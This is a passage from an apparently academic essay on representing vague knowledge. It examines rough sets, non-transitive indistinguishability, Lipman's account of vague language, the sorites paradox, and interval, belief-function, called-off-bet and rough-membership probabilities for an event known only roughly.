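In ordinary logic, both of the last two columns would read "nobody". Each alternative gives "nobody" in only one of them. When a description leaves a class in doubt, no choice of "not" in the algebra of pairs gives "nobody" in both.

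### Two crisp sets instead of one

The obvious reply is to use two sets. Xiao and Zang define a rough set as "a pair of crisp sets", and Pawlak (1997) likewise introduced the approximations as precise stand-ins for a vague concept. If a rough set is a pair of crisp sets, then a pair of crisp sets represents it perfectly. The pair passes all three tests, because different rough sets have different pairs, the pair contains no distinction that the rough set lacks, and the algebra of pairs is the algebra of rough sets. The impossibility result therefore concerns only single sets.

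Proposition 2 does not cover all single sets, because it depends on the unstated restriction that the crisp set is a subset of the original state space. If we make two copies of the 71 heights and label one "certainly" and the other "possibly", the pair for "tall" becomes one ordinary set of labelled heights, with 30 members from the "certainly" copy and 41 from the "possibly" copy. Union and intersection still give "or" and "and". For "not", we take the complement and then swap the labels, which correctly makes "not tall" certain from 140 to 169 and possible from 140 to 180. This does not contradict the theorem about "or" and "not", because "not" is no longer the plain complement.

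The reply treats a rough set as a pair of approximations, but this is not the only definition. According to *The Evolution of Rough Sets 1970s-1981* (2025), the 1981 report that launched the theory defined the approximations but did not explicitly define a rough set. On the main rival definition, a rough set is the family of all sets with the same two approximations. This does not help Xiao and Zang, since a family of crisp sets is just as exact as a pair.

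A more promising defence is that, because of higher-order vagueness, a pair with exact edges misdescribes "tall". But this objection applies equally to the paper's rough set. If rough sets represent vague knowledge faithfully, then exact mathematical objects can represent vague knowledge. If they do not, then Proposition 2 is a theorem about rough sets that tells us little about vague knowledge, and its positive half offers no better alternative. Xiao's later paper, which starts instead from indistinguishability between neighbouring states, is partly a way to avoid this dilemma.

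The pair is still a flawed stand-in for the set of flu patients, where the doubt comes from ignorance. Patient p2 either has the virus or does not, so "flu or not flu" should be certain for p2, but the rule for pairs leaves p2 in doubt. This happens because the lower approximation of a union can be larger than the union of the lower approximations, a general fact that Greco and colleagues list. The pairs therefore preserve the operations that the algebra defines on rough sets, but not the operations on the sets that the doctor was trying to approximate.

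Ciucci and Dubois (2014) reached a similar conclusion in *Three-Valued Logics, Uncertainty Management and Rough Sets*, a survey of these systems. They found the algebra elegant, but they could give the connectives only a very limited interpretation in terms of an original set that had been approximated, and they doubted that such logics were relevant in practice. The logics may suit "tall" better. Many people would hesitate to call a man of 175 cm "certainly tall or not tall", and for them the rule for pairs gives the right answer.

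### A family of sharp sets

A different exact object works better for those who would not hesitate, and for the doctor. In *Vagueness and Roughness*, Zbigniew Bonikowski and Urszula Wybraniec-Skardowska keep all the crisp sets that could represent a vague term, not just the lower and upper limits.

They give an example of five scientific papers that have been cited 125, 150, 200, 245 and 245 times. Someone calls one of the two most cited papers "valuable", which could mean that it has at least 150, 200, 240 or 270 citations. Each threshold picks out a set of papers, and the vague set for "valuable" is the family of these four sets. Its lower limit, the papers that belong to all four sets, is empty because no paper has 270 citations. Its upper limit, the papers that belong to at least one of the sets, contains the four papers with 150 or more. A paper with 245 citations belongs to three of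 the four sets, so its degree of membership is 3/4.

Negating a family takes the complement of each set in it, and joining two families takes the union of their matched members. "Valuable or not valuable" therefore joins each set with its own complement and contains every paper under every cut. They prove that vague sets under these operations form a Boolean algebra, so vague sets obey the same laws as ordinary sets, while the pairs do not. This approach resembles supervaluationism in philosophy, on which a statement is true if it is true under every acceptable way of making its words precise.

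The family has to record which cut each set comes from, as well as contain the right sets. Suppose "tall" could mean "over 171 cm" or "over 175 cm". If we match each cut with its own negation, "tall or not tall" is true of everyone, but if we match "over 175 cm" with the negation of "over 171 cm", it leaves out the men from 172 to 175 cm.

We may not know which possible set for one concept goes with which possible set for another. Going by the symptoms, the flu patients are {p1, p2, p3, p6} or {p1, p3, p5, p6}. If exactly one patient smokes and it is p2 or p5, the smokers are {p2} or {p5}. If we match the two lists in that order, the smoker certainly has flu, but if we reverse one list, the smoker certainly does not. The symptoms give no reason to prefer either matching, so picking one would fail *nothing added*. Listing every combination avoids this, because each entry then specifies both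 who has flu and who smokes.

If we include the cut in the state, the family becomes a crisp set again. For "tall", 12 cuts are compatible with limits at 170 and 180 cm, from "over 169 cm" to "over 180 cm". Pairing each cut with each of the 71 heights gives a larger state space of 852 combinations, in which "tall" is the set of combinations where the height exceeds the cut. "And", "or" and "not" are then ordinary intersection, union and complement. The theorem about "or" and "not" does not apply, because it concerns an algebra in which "tall or not tall" is in doubt at 175 cm, and we are no longer trying to keep that algebra. This approach requires a complete list of acceptable cuts, and the first and last cuts on that list are still exact.

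### From sets to numbers

The argument against numbers is that a number is a crisp set and no crisp set can represent a rough set, so no number can. A number is a crisp set if it names a state, such as a height of 180 cm or earnings of two dollars a share. But the 73% in the Pfizer drug example is a probability, and it does not pick out a subset of the possible sales figures. A probability distribution over sales does not pick one out either, so Proposition 2 does not cover the 73% or the distribution.

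Rough sets have a good numerical representation, which gives each object 1 if it is certainly in the set, 0 if it is certainly out and 1/2 if it is in the boundary. For flu, patients p1 to p6 get 1, 1/2, 1, 0, 1/2 and 1. *Rough sets and three-valued structures* (2019) traces this function to a 1985 paper by Pawlak. Zadeh's rules for combining degrees, applied to these values, reproduce the algebra of pairs exactly. For a word like "tall", the numbers 170 and 180 fix the whole table. One could even write them as the single number 170180, but that would merely encode them, like the bar code discussed earlier.

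A defender could answer that the 1/2 is not a quantity. *Defining rough sets as core-support pairs of three-valued functions* (2020) uses the letter u instead, and nothing changes. Zadeh's rules only compare values and exchange 0 and 1, so they depend only on the order of the values. Averaging 1/2 and 1 does not give a meaningful 3/4. This point is closer to what the economists need, because a forecast or a price requires a weighted average, and the weights need a source. But it is a claim about which arithmetic vague knowledge supports, and it needs its own argument.

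Suppose a table gives, for each height, the probability that a competent speaker would call a man of that height "tall". The probability is 0 below 170 cm, 1 above 180 cm and something in between for the 11 heights in the boundary. Both limits can be read off the table, so it loses nothing that the rough set contains. Its only possible fault is the 11 extra numbers, which fail *nothing added* unless evidence about how people talk supports them. The fact that the numbers are exact does not show that such evidence is missing, or settle what probabilities a listener should have after hearing the word.

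Xiao and Zang also deny that ranges and intervals can carry vagueness. They are right about intervals in the usual sense. "John is between 170 and 180 cm tall" describes an exact event, which excludes a height of 181 cm. But the same two numbers can also mark the range in which it is arguable whether a man is tall, and then a man of 181 cm is clearly tall. In finance, only the usual sense has an established notation. If an analyst writes "$2.10 to $2.30", clients will read it as a range of likely earnings, even if the analyst meant the range in which it is a matter of opinion whether earnings are "strong".

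## Vague knowledge as indistinguishability that is not transitive

Symptoms sort patients into separate classes because two patients either have the same entries in the table or they don't, but taste does not sort cups of coffee this way. Halpern (2018) points out in *Intransitivity and Vagueness* that nobody can taste the difference one grain of sugar makes, whatever the cup already contains, yet people can easily tell a cup with 1,000 grains from a cup with none. R. Duncan Luce described the same effect in 1956, in a passage quoted in Hammond's *How Restrictive Are Information Partitions?* (1996). Luce imagined a drinker who prefers one cube of sugar to five, and 401 cups that run from one cube to five in steps of a hundredth of a cube. The drinker is indifferent between any two neighbouring cups but prefers the first cup to the last.

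A relation is *transitive* if, whenever it holds between a and b and between b and c, it also holds between a and c. "Has the same symptoms as" is transitive, but "tastes the same as" is not. Suppose a drinker can't tell an amount of sugar a from an amount b, or b from an amount c, but can tell a from c. The groups of amounts that taste alike are then {a, b} and {b, c}. These groups form a *cover*, a collection of sets that together contain everything but may overlap. They don't form a partition, because both contain b.

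A *tolerance* or *similarity* is a relation that is reflexive and symmetric but need not be transitive. Järvinen and Radeleczki (2013) argue in *Rough sets determined by tolerances* that such relations represent indistinguishability better than Pawlak's equivalence relations, because transitivity is the least obvious property of indistinguishability.

In a partition, an object's class contains everything like it, and the members of the class are all like each other. When similarity is not transitive, the objects like a given object may be unlike each other. For example, the set of objects like b is {a, b, c}, but a and c are unlike each other. The largest groups whose members are all alike are {a, b} and {b, c}, which the *Handbook of Rough Set Extensions and Uncertainty Models* (2026) calls maximal tolerance blocks.

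Pawlak's formulas still work if we replace the equivalence class of x with the set of everything indistinguishable from x. Järvinen and Radeleczki (2024) study this generalisation in detail in *The structure of rough sets defined by reflexive relations*. With this change, the lower approximation of {a, b} is {a}, because if the amount is b, the drinker cannot rule out c and so cannot be certain that it is a or b. The upper approximation is {a, b, c}.

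Indistinguishability that is not transitive can represent doubt about where doubt begins, which a partition leaves out. Suppose heights are in whole centimetres and an onlooker can tell two men's heights apart by eye only if they differ by at least 3 cm. He can be certain that a man is over 180 cm only if the man is at least 183 cm tall. He can be certain that he is certain only from 185 cm, because a man of 184 cm looks the same to him as a man of 182 cm, about whom he would be in doubt. Each further round raises the limit by another 2 cm, and after fifteen rounds no height up to 210 cm qualifies. In Pawlak's original model, which uses a partition, a second round changes nothing. Even without transitivity, however, every round still gives an exact limit.

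### Xiao's model

Xiao (2025, revised 2026) defines knowledge as the set K of pairs of states that a person can tell apart. In the three-cup example, K contains only the pair of a and c. K is empty for someone who knows nothing and contains every pair for someone who knows everything. The partitions that economists normally use are the special case in which indistinguishability is transitive. When it is not, Xiao calls the knowledge vague.

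His Proposition 1 is that vague knowledge does not partition the state space but is still informative. Because the relation is not transitive, the proof can use three states a, b and c where the person cannot tell a from b or b from c but can tell a from c. A partition would have to put a and b in the same class, and b and c in the same class, so a and c would also share a class, although she can tell them apart. So no partition can represent what she knows. But K contains the pair of a and c, so she knows more than someone whose K is empty.

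This is correct and a useful reply to the convention that a signal carries no information unless it partitions the state space.

Proposition 2 concerns what such a person can say. Let X be a set of states that she might express in words, and write x ~ y if she cannot tell x from y. Xiao defines a lower and an upper boundary for X. The lower one is in effect its core:

core(X) = { x in X : x ~ y for every y in X }

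upper(X) = { x : x ~ y for some y in core(X) }

The core contains the members of X that are like every other member, and the upper boundary adds whatever is like at least one of them. X has a sharp edge if the two coincide and a blurred edge otherwise. Faithfulness still means including whatever she cannot tell apart from the core and excluding whatever she can. According to Proposition 2, only sets with blurred edges can express vague knowledge faithfully.

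Suppose that b is in the core of X and that X has a sharp edge. Since a and c are both like b, they are in the upper boundary, and since the edge is sharp, they are also in the core. But members of the core are like every member of X, and therefore like each other, so a must be like c. This contradicts the assumption that she can tell them apart.

### Where the model holds and where it fails

The argument assumes that b, the state in the middle, is in the core. Suppose the cup might also contain salt instead of sugar, and call this state d. Nobody confuses d with a, b or c. Then the core and upper boundary of {d} are both {d}, so its edge is sharp. The set is also a faithful expression, since it includes everything like d and excludes everything else, but the relation as a whole is still not transitive. Proposition 2, as Xiao first stated it, therefore holds only for some sets.

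A set with a non-empty core has a sharp edge exactly when the members of the core are all alike and nothing outside the core is like any of them. There is no such set among Luce's 401 cups, because small steps connect every cup to every other. But someone can be vague about how sweet the coffee is and exact about whether it is salted, just as an analyst can be vague about a firm's prospects and exact about whether it has filed for bankruptcy.

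For the three cups, the results below compare Xiao's definitions with Pawlak's rule applied to similarity. The sets {c} and {b, c} mirror {a} and {a, b}.

| Set | Lower, Pawlak's rule | Upper, Pawlak's rule | Core, Xiao | Upper, Xiao |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {a} | none | a, b | a | a, b |
| {b} | none | all | b | all |
| {a, b} | a | all | a, b | all |
| {a, c} | none | all | none | none |
| {a, b, c} | all | all | b | all |

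Few of these sets are faithful by Xiao's condition. {a} fails because it leaves out b, which is indistinguishable from a. {b} and {c} fail for the same reason, and {a, c} has no core. {a, b, c} passes, since its core is b and every state is like b. {a, b} is harder to classify because c is like one core state, b, and unlike the other, a. If being unlike a is enough to exclude c, then {a, b} and {b, c} are both faithful. If being like b is enough to include c, as in the definition of the upper boundary, both fail. The only faithful set would then be the whole state space, which gives a listener no information.

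Pawlak's lower approximation contains the states in which the drinker can be certain that X is the case, while Xiao's core contains the states most typical of X. The difference is clearest for {a, b, c}. One of the three must be the case, so the drinker can be certain of {a, b, c} in every state, but a and c are borderline by Xiao's definitions.

Xiao's definitions also mishandle "not". They put c in the core of {c}, which makes it a clear case of "neither a nor b", and in the upper boundary of {a, b}, which makes it a possible case of "a or b". Pawlak's rule never does this, because it still handles "not" correctly when the relation is not transitive. Xiao's pairs therefore fail the test of *operations kept*.

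The heights are a harder test, because "tall" is the standard example of a vague word. For the onlooker who cannot see differences of less than 3 cm, the set X of heights from 181 to 210 cm has no core, because no height looks the same as both 181 and 210. In this model, only sets that span 4 cm or less have a core. The definitions therefore fail for a word like "tall", whose clear cases look very different from one another. They do work for approximations such as "about 175 cm". If we take that to mean 173 to 177 cm, its core is 175, its upper boundary is the whole set, and it is faithful.

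A defender could let the relation depend on the word, as in *Rough concepts* (2019), whose models have a separate, possibly non-transitive relation for each predicate. Suppose the doubtful heights for "tall" run from 170 to 180 cm, and two heights count as alike unless one is clearly tall and the other clearly not. Then 160 is like 175 and 175 is like 190, but 160 is unlike 190. The core of the set from 181 up is the set itself, and its upper boundary starts at 170, which is the rough set for "tall" in Xiao and Zang's example. But writing down this relation requires knowing where the clear cases begin, so the relation cannot explain the word's vagueness.

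K is also an ordinary set. Every pair of states is either in it or not, so there is a smallest number of grains that the drinker can tell from none. K therefore expresses the vague knowledge completely as a crisp set of pairs, but Proposition 2, like Xiao and Zang's proposition about rough sets, is about subsets of the original state space.

### Why speakers would choose vague words

Xiao places vagueness in knowledge, and not only in language, because of the puzzle of why language is vague, which the economist Barton Lipman has worked on since 1999. The full abstract of Lipman (2025), *Why is Language Vague?*, is "I don't know."

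Lipman sets up a game between a speaker and a listener who want the same thing. The speaker observes a state, such as a man's height, and chooses one of a limited number of words, and the listener acts on that word. If the speaker follows a definite rule, always using the same word for the same height, each word corresponds to an exact set of heights and the language is precise. We can make it vague by letting the speaker sometimes use one word and sometimes another for the same height. Lipman proves that this never does better than the best precise language, because the expected result of a mixed rule is an average of the results of the definite rules it mixes, and an average cannot exceed the best of them.

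In his main example, the speaker has two words with which to describe Mr X to someone who will collect him at the airport. The listener can rank the people there by height but cannot measure them, and may ask one person whether he is Mr X. The best language uses "tall" if Mr X is above the median height and "short" if he is below it. The listener then asks the tallest or the shortest person, respectively.

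With two other travellers, this succeeds 7 times in 12, compared with 4 times in 12 for guessing without any words. If the speaker instead uses "tall" more gradually, with a probability equal to the share of the population that is shorter than Mr X, the listener should still ask the tallest person on hearing "tall", but now succeeds only 6 times in 12. For example, if Mr X is taller than 80% of people, he is the tallest of the three with probability 0.64 and the shortest with probability 0.04. Yet one time in five the speaker says "short", and the listener asks the shortest person.

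Lipman considers the obvious defences of vagueness and finds that none of them works in the game. If words depend on context, the height cut-offs can too, with one for newborns and another for basketball players. If the speaker cannot see the height exactly, she has beliefs about it, and a precise language could sort those beliefs into exact groups. He argues that replacing her probabilities with sets of probabilities would not help, because a precise language could sort those sets as well. He accepts that some definitions are hard to remember, but that does not explain why vague meanings would be easier to remember than exact ones.

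He concluded that people have a vague view of the world, rather than a precise view that they communicate vaguely, and he knew of no model of a vague view. Xiao's K is an attempt to provide one.

In a postscript, Lipman says that more recent work has made real progress. Paul Égré and Benjamin Spector, for example, argue that a vague word can convey probabilities. Lipman objects that their account assumes it is harder for a speaker to state her probabilities directly, since otherwise his theorem applies again.

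### Putting the perception into the state

Halpern and Hammond had already argued that intransitive judgements like Luce's do not require giving up partitions. They describe the state more fully, so that it includes what the person perceives as well as how much sugar is in the cup.

Halpern illustrates this with a robot that measures sweetness. Its sensor reads 0 for up to 9 grains, 1 for 10 to 19 grains, and so on, but its count can be off by up to 4 grains. Two equally sweet cups can therefore give readings that are one apart, so the robot reports two cups as equally sweet if their readings differ by at most one. Cups with 5, 15 and 25 grains always give the readings 0, 1 and 2. The robot reports the first two as equal and the last two as equal, but the first and last as different.

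The robot's reports that two cups are equal are not transitive, but the relation "gives the same reading as" is. Halpern says that the robot will always report a difference between cups that differ by at least 18 grains, but his own rule guarantees this only when they differ by at least 28. A cup with 6 grains can read 1, and a cup with 24 always reads 2, so the robot may call them equal.

Hammond works with states of knowledge. Suppose that each amount of sugar led to exactly one state of knowledge, so that the cups the drinker could not rule out were {a, b} when the cup was a, {a, b, c} when it was b, and {b, c} when it was c. A drinker who was aware of what she could rule out would then be able to identify the cup. If she can rule out c, the cup must be a, because with b she could not rule out c. Hammond credits this kind of inference to the economist John Geanakoplos. It shows that a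 similarity relation cannot fully describe the knowledge of someone who can reflect on it, unless the same cup can taste different on different occasions.

Hammond therefore allows several perceptions for each amount. Suppose that a always tastes weak, c always tastes strong, and b sometimes tastes weak and sometimes strong. The larger state space has four states:

| | Tastes weak | Tastes strong |
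|---|---|---|
| a | possible | impossible |
| b | possible | possible |
| c | impossible | possible |

The drinker knows how the coffee tastes, so her knowledge partitions the four possible states into the two that taste weak and the two that taste strong. After a weak taste she knows that the amount is a or b, and after a strong one that it is b or c. We recover the original relation by calling two amounts alike when they can produce the same taste, so a is like b and b is like c, but a is not like c.

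This also explains why Pawlak's rule and Xiao's definition disagree about {a, b}. If the cup is a, the drinker is bound to learn that it is a or b. If the cup is b, she will learn this only if it happens to taste weak. Pawlak's rule keeps only a, the state in which she is bound to learn it, while the core {a, b} contains the states in which she may learn it.

The construction works for every similarity relation. If each maximal block has its own perception, which any state in the block can produce, then two states can produce the same perception exactly when they are similar. So non-transitive judgements can never rule out that someone's knowledge is a partition of some larger state space. Xiao's Proposition 1 is true of the states he starts with, but a defender of partitions can always choose other states.

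The larger state space also partly answers Lipman's question. If the drinker says "weak" when the coffee tastes weak and "strong" when it tastes strong, she follows a definite rule, which is consistent with his theorem. Yet she will describe the same amount of sugar, b, with different words on different days. Halpern counts a term as vague if its use varies in this way, between speakers or for the same speaker, so her language is vague about sugar even though it is exact about tastes. But this explains only the vagueness that comes from noisy perception, not the doubt about "tall" that remains after measuring.

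### What the larger state space costs

K does not determine the perceptions. If we added a third taste, "medium", that only b can produce, K would stay the same, but the drinker would sometimes know that the cup was b. Someone who knows only which pairs she can tell apart therefore has to invent some detail to build the partition, which fails the test of *nothing added*. A Bayesian would also have to specify how often b tastes weak, which K does not give.

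The drinker must also know her own perception exactly, a condition Hammond makes explicit. This is easy to accept for "weak" and "strong", but a realistic model of 401 cups needs many tastes, and neighbouring tastes might be as hard to tell apart as neighbouring cups. Indistinguishability would then fail to be transitive among the perceptions. Enlarging the state space again to include what she thinks of her perception would raise the same doubt about those thoughts.

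Each perception also has exact edges. In Hammond's own model of the coffee drinker there are eleven mental states, and each covers a range one cube wide that overlaps the next by half a cube. The fourth runs from 1.5 cubes up to, but not including, 2.5. A drinker in this state can rule out a cup with 2.5 cubes but not one with 2.49, a finer distinction than anyone can taste. Halpern's robot can get a reading of 2 from 16 grains but not from 15. Halpern uses this against Williamson, who argues that someone looking at a crowd of exactly n people cannot know that it does not contain exactly n − 1. Halpern is right about the robot. For a person, Williamson's assumption seems much more plausible, and it is a lot to give up for the sake of a partition.

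If each taste became gradually less likely as the amount of sugar moved away from its centre, but never impossible, the model would have no exact edges. Any amount could then produce any taste, so the drinker could not tell any two amounts apart with certainty. K would be empty, and everything she knows would be in the probabilities. A model of noisy perception therefore has either exact edges somewhere or no strict indistinguishability to start from.

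Halpern extends his approach to words such as "thin" by treating a speaker's cut-off at a given moment as part of her subjective state. Whether a man is thin then depends on both his measurements and the judge's state. This explains how people can change their minds about borderline cases, but it assumes that, at each moment, a speaker who knew the measurements would be ready to answer yes or no. Halpern says that one could easily add a third answer, "I'm not prepared to say", but concedes that the problem would then be to determine when she starts to give it.

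The better description depends on what the doubt is about. For sugar, enlarging the state space seems right, because the cup contains a definite amount of sugar and taste is a noisy measure of it. For a man measured at 175 cm, the extra variable would have to be a cut-off in the speaker's head, and it is unclear whether there is one. Hammond ends by remarking that anyone who wants an interesting departure from partitions needs "more vagueness about what is known" than his general model allows, or people who do not draw all the logical consequences of what they know.

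### The heap

The paradox of the heap, which goes back to Eubulides of Miletus around 400 BCE, is about what happens when many small steps follow one another. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives it as three statements that all seem true: ten thousand grains make a heap, adding or removing one grain never changes whether something is a heap, and one grain does not make a heap. They cannot all be true, because by the second statement, removing grains one at a time from the ten thousand would leave a single grain that is still a heap.

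Making indistinguishability non-transitive does not remove the paradox, because the second statement still passes "heap" from each pile to the next, whether or not the first pile looks like the last. But a non-transitive relation allows a weaker statement to replace it: if a pile is clearly a heap, then any pile that looks the same is at least possibly a heap. This is true for every set, both with Pawlak's rule and with Xiao's definitions, and it cannot be repeated from pile to pile, because "possibly a heap" is too weak to start the next step. The drawback is that there is an exact last pile that is clearly a heap.

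Halpern rejects the second statement too, without accepting that there is a fixed number of grains at which every pile stops being a heap. In his model the answer depends on the pile and on the person, including how often she has already been asked. If someone keeps removing grains and asking her, she will at some point say that it is no longer a heap, but that point may be different on another day. He suggests that people find the second statement convincing because they imagine being asked for the first time, and someone who has just called a pile a heap is unlikely to change her mind over one grain.

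Tzouvaras (2026), in *An observer-based approach to the sorites paradox*, proposes that a pile stops being a heap while nobody is looking. An observer who watched without interruption would never see the change, but everyone's observation has gaps, and the pile's status can change during one. Statements about the pile have no truth value during the gaps, and the resulting logic has three values.

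Epistemicists hold that a heap ends at an exact number of grains, which nobody can know. They have usually accepted that this conflicts with the intuition that one grain makes no difference. Watson denies the conflict because he thinks the intuition supports only a general rule about heaps as such, not a law that applies to every pile without exception.

Halpern and Tzouvaras both explain how a person's verdict on whether a pile is a heap can change even though she never notices the pile changing. Neither explains why someone looking at a single medium-sized pile may still not want to say whether it is a heap, even when she can look for as long as she likes and knows how many grains it contains.

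## What probability to give an event known only roughly

Anyone who sets a premium or chooses a treatment needs probabilities, even for events that the available knowledge describes only roughly. Suppose a doctor uses the patient table to estimate how often each combination of symptoms will occur, counting the six patients equally. The four classes with one patient each get probability 1/6, and the class of p2 and p5 gets 1/3. She can find the probability of any definable set by adding up the probabilities of its classes. "Has flu" is not definable, so she cannot find its probability this way.

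She knows that the symptoms of p1, p3 and p6 go with flu, that those of p4 do not, and that those of p2 and p5 sometimes do. If she picked one of these six people at random, the probability of flu would be 4/6, because exactly one of p2 and p5 has it. But she wants to know about the next patient, and the table gives very little evidence about t, the share of future patients with the symptoms of p2 and p5 who will have flu.

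Milne (2008), in *Bets and Boundaries*, proposes two ways to assign a probability to an event known only roughly. For "has flu", one gives the interval from 1/2 to 5/6 and the other gives 3/4. A third method, counting how many patients in each class have flu, gives 2/3.

### The interval

The interval runs from the probability of the lower approximation to the probability of the upper one. Patients p1, p3 and p6 certainly have flu, which gives a lower end of 1/2, and adding the class of p2 and p5 gives an upper end of 5/6. The lower end for an event is always 1 minus the upper end for its negation, and the interval for "does not have flu" is from 1/6 to 1/2.

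These two numbers bound the probabilities that the doctor's knowledge allows. If a share t of the doubtful patients have flu, then:

p(flu) = 1/2 + t/3

This is 1/2 if none of them has flu and 5/6 if all of them do. Each value of t from 0 to 1 gives a probability function. Together these functions form a *credal set*, a set of probability functions that represents one state of belief. The *lower probability* of an event is the smallest value that any function in the set gives it, and the *upper probability* is the largest.

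The same reasoning works for any table. Couso and Dubois (2014), in *Statistical reasoning with set-valued information*, write the functions in the credal set as:

p(A) = sum over all classes E of m(E) × p_E(A)

Here m(E) is the known probability of class E, and p_E is any way of dividing it among the members of E. However we divide it, a class inside A adds its whole probability to that of A, and a class outside A adds nothing. A class partly inside A can add anything from nothing to its whole probability. The smallest possible probability of A is therefore that of its lower approximation, and the largest is that of its upper approximation.

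We can also read the two bounds as prices. For a ticket that pays 1 if the next patient has flu, the doctor would pay up to 1/2 and would accept 5/6 or more, but at 2/3 she would neither buy nor sell. Bruno de Finetti's classic argument for precise probabilities assumes that anyone who refuses to buy a bet at some price is willing to sell it at that price. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal appendix* recounts that C. A. B. Smith questioned this assumption in 1961, and that Walley built his theory on the weaker assumption that buying and selling prices may differ. By the *envelope theorem*, someone's buying prices are coherent exactly when they are the lower probabilities of some set of probability functions.

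The credal set passes all three tests of faithfulness for this doctor. It keeps the probabilities of all the classes, leaves t open, and contains only functions that handle "and", "or" and "not" correctly. The interval alone fails *nothing lost*. The set {p1, p2, p3, p4} also has the interval from 1/2 to 5/6, although it includes p4, who certainly does not have flu. The interval is also the same for a doctor who thinks t could be anything and for one who knows that these symptoms come from a single outbreak, which either is flu or is not, so that t is either 0 or 1.

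### Belief functions

The interval is an example of a *belief function*, an idea that Arthur Dempster introduced in 1967 and Glenn Shafer developed into a theory of evidence in 1976. A belief function starts with weights, called masses, which add up to 1 and can be given to sets of possibilities as well as to single ones. For the next patient the possibilities are flu and no flu, and the table gives:

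- 1/2 to {flu}, for the symptoms of p1, p3 and p6;
- 1/6 to {no flu}, for the symptoms of p4;
- 1/3 to {flu, no flu}, for the symptoms that p2 and p5 share.

The *belief* in an event is the total mass of the non-empty sets that lie inside it, and its *plausibility* is the total mass of the sets that overlap it. For flu these are 1/2 and 5/6, the endpoints of the interval. If every set with mass contains just one possibility, belief and plausibility are equal and form an ordinary probability function.

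*Belief functions and rough sets* (Campagner, Ciucci and Denœux, 2022) surveys the results that connect the two theories. If each class of patients has a mass equal to its probability, the belief in any concept is the probability of its lower approximation, and the plausibility is the probability of its upper approximation. Belief is the total mass of the classes that lie inside the concept, and these classes make up the lower approximation. Plausibility is the total mass of the classes that overlap the concept, which make up the upper approximation.

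Pawlak noticed this connection early. Ronald Fagin and Halpern showed in 1991 that belief functions arise in general when someone knows the probabilities of only some events, and Yiyu Yao and Pawan Lingras later extended the connection to relations other than Pawlak's. A belief function comes from one of Pawlak's tables only if the sets with positive mass form a partition and each set's mass is the fraction of all the objects it contains.

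The objects can also be symptoms instead of patients. *Interval Structure* (2013) relates a set of symptoms to a set of diseases. The lower approximation of a group of diseases then contains the symptoms compatible only with diseases in that group. Campagner and colleagues report that this more general construction can produce any belief function whose masses are fractions.

For a probability function p and any two events X and Y, p(X or Y) equals p(X) + p(Y) − p(X and Y). For a belief function, the left side can be larger than the right but never smaller. For example, the doctor's belief that the next patient has the symptoms of p2 and p5 is 1/3, but her belief that he has them with flu is 0, and so is her belief that he has them without flu. Belief functions satisfy similar inequalities for any number of events, and Milne notes that the lower probabilities from Pawlak's rough sets satisfy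 all these inequalities too.

Not every credal set has this property. Suppose someone has glued two fair coins together side by side, with either the same faces up or opposite faces up, and we don't know which. Each coin lands heads with probability 1/2 either way. The lower probability that both land heads is 0, because the faces may be opposite. The lower probability that at least one lands heads is 1/2, because they may be the same. A belief function would have to give "at least one heads" a value of at least 1/2 + 1/2 − 0 = 1, so these lower probabilities aren't a belief function. *Using Sets of Probability Measures to Represent Uncertainty* makes the general point that every belief function is a lower probability, but not the other way round.

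Pawlak called rough sets objective, because anyone can compute the approximations from the table, and Shafer's theory subjective, because an expert supplies the beliefs. Campagner and colleagues reply that we can also compute belief functions from data. This is true, but the doctor still has to judge whether the six patients are a good guide to the next one.

### The called-off bet

Milne's other proposal treats the rough event as a *conditional event*. On the natural reading, this is a bet on flu that wins if the patient is in the lower approximation, loses if he is outside the upper one, and is void, with stakes returned, if he is in the boundary.

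Suppose the ticket costs q and pays 1 if it wins. The buyer gains 1 − q with probability 1/2, loses q with probability 1/6, and otherwise comes out even. The fair price is the one at which the gain and the loss balance:

(1/2)(1 − q) = (1/6)q, so q = (1/2) / (1/2 + 1/6) = 3/4

By the same calculation, a called-off bet on "does not have flu" costs 1/4, so the two prices add up to 1.

The price is the probability of flu among patients whose symptoms settle the question. To use it as a credence that the next patient has flu, the doctor would have to assume that flu is as common among the doubtful patients as among the clear ones, so that t = 3/4 and 1/2 + (3/4)/3 = 3/4. Nothing in the table supports this assumption, so the number satisfies *nothing added* as the price of a bet but not as a credence. It fails *nothing lost* in both uses, because an event with no boundary and a probability of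 3/4 would have the same price.

Called-off bets also give the wrong price for "or". A called-off bet that the next patient will be one of the certain flu cases costs 1/2. One that the patient will have flu and the symptoms of p2 and p5 costs 0, because it can never win. Every flu case falls under one of these two events, so a called-off bet on flu should cost 1/2, but it costs 3/4.

Milne had in mind cases where no available evidence could remove the imprecision, for example because of the limits of a measuring device. Cancelling the bet is sensible in those cases. It is also sensible if the bet is that John is tall and he turns out to be 175 cm, since no referee could say who had won. The rule is odd for a bet that p2 has flu, because a laboratory can find out whether p2 has the virus, and the loser would then have no grounds for asking for his money back.

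It is also unclear whether such events have a single objective chance. *Vague chance* discusses urns that contain some clearly red marbles and some borderline ones. Suppose we compare the chance of drawing a red marble from one urn with the chance of drawing a green marble from another. The appealing answer that there is no fact about which is more likely would require giving up the standard assumption that chances obey the probability calculus. The calculus gives each event a real number, and any two real numbers are either equal or one is larger.

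### Rough membership

The third answer uses the proportion of each class that has flu. The *rough membership* of an object x in a set X is:

μ(x) = |[x] ∩ X| / |[x]|

Yao (2004), in *Semantics of Fuzzy Sets in Rough Set Theory*, interprets this as the probability that an object belongs to X, given that it belongs to the class of x. The probability is 1 for p1, p3 and p6, 0 for p4, and 1/2 for p2 and p5. The average over the six patients is 2/3.

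The three-valued function that assigns 1/2 to every boundary object gives the same six numbers, but here the 1/2 is a frequency. If two out of three patients with the same symptoms had flu, all three would have a rough membership of 2/3.

The lower approximation contains the objects with membership 1, and the upper approximation contains those with membership above 0, so the membership function determines both. An object's membership in "not X" is 1 minus its membership in X. Unlike Zadeh's rules for fuzzy degrees, rough membership gives "has flu and does not have flu" the value 0 for everyone, because no patient belongs to both sets. An object's memberships a in X and b in Y only bound its membership in "X and Y", which lies between the larger of 0 and a + b − 1 and the smaller of a and b. Credences in two claims bound the credence in their conjunction in the same way.

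The three answers respond very differently when the doctor has fewer symptoms to go on.

| Symptoms used | Interval | Called-off bet | Average rough membership |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 1/2 to 5/6 | 3/4 | 2/3 |
| Temperature | 1/3 to 5/6 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Headache and muscle pain | 1/6 to 1 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Headache | 0 to 1 | no price | 2/3 |

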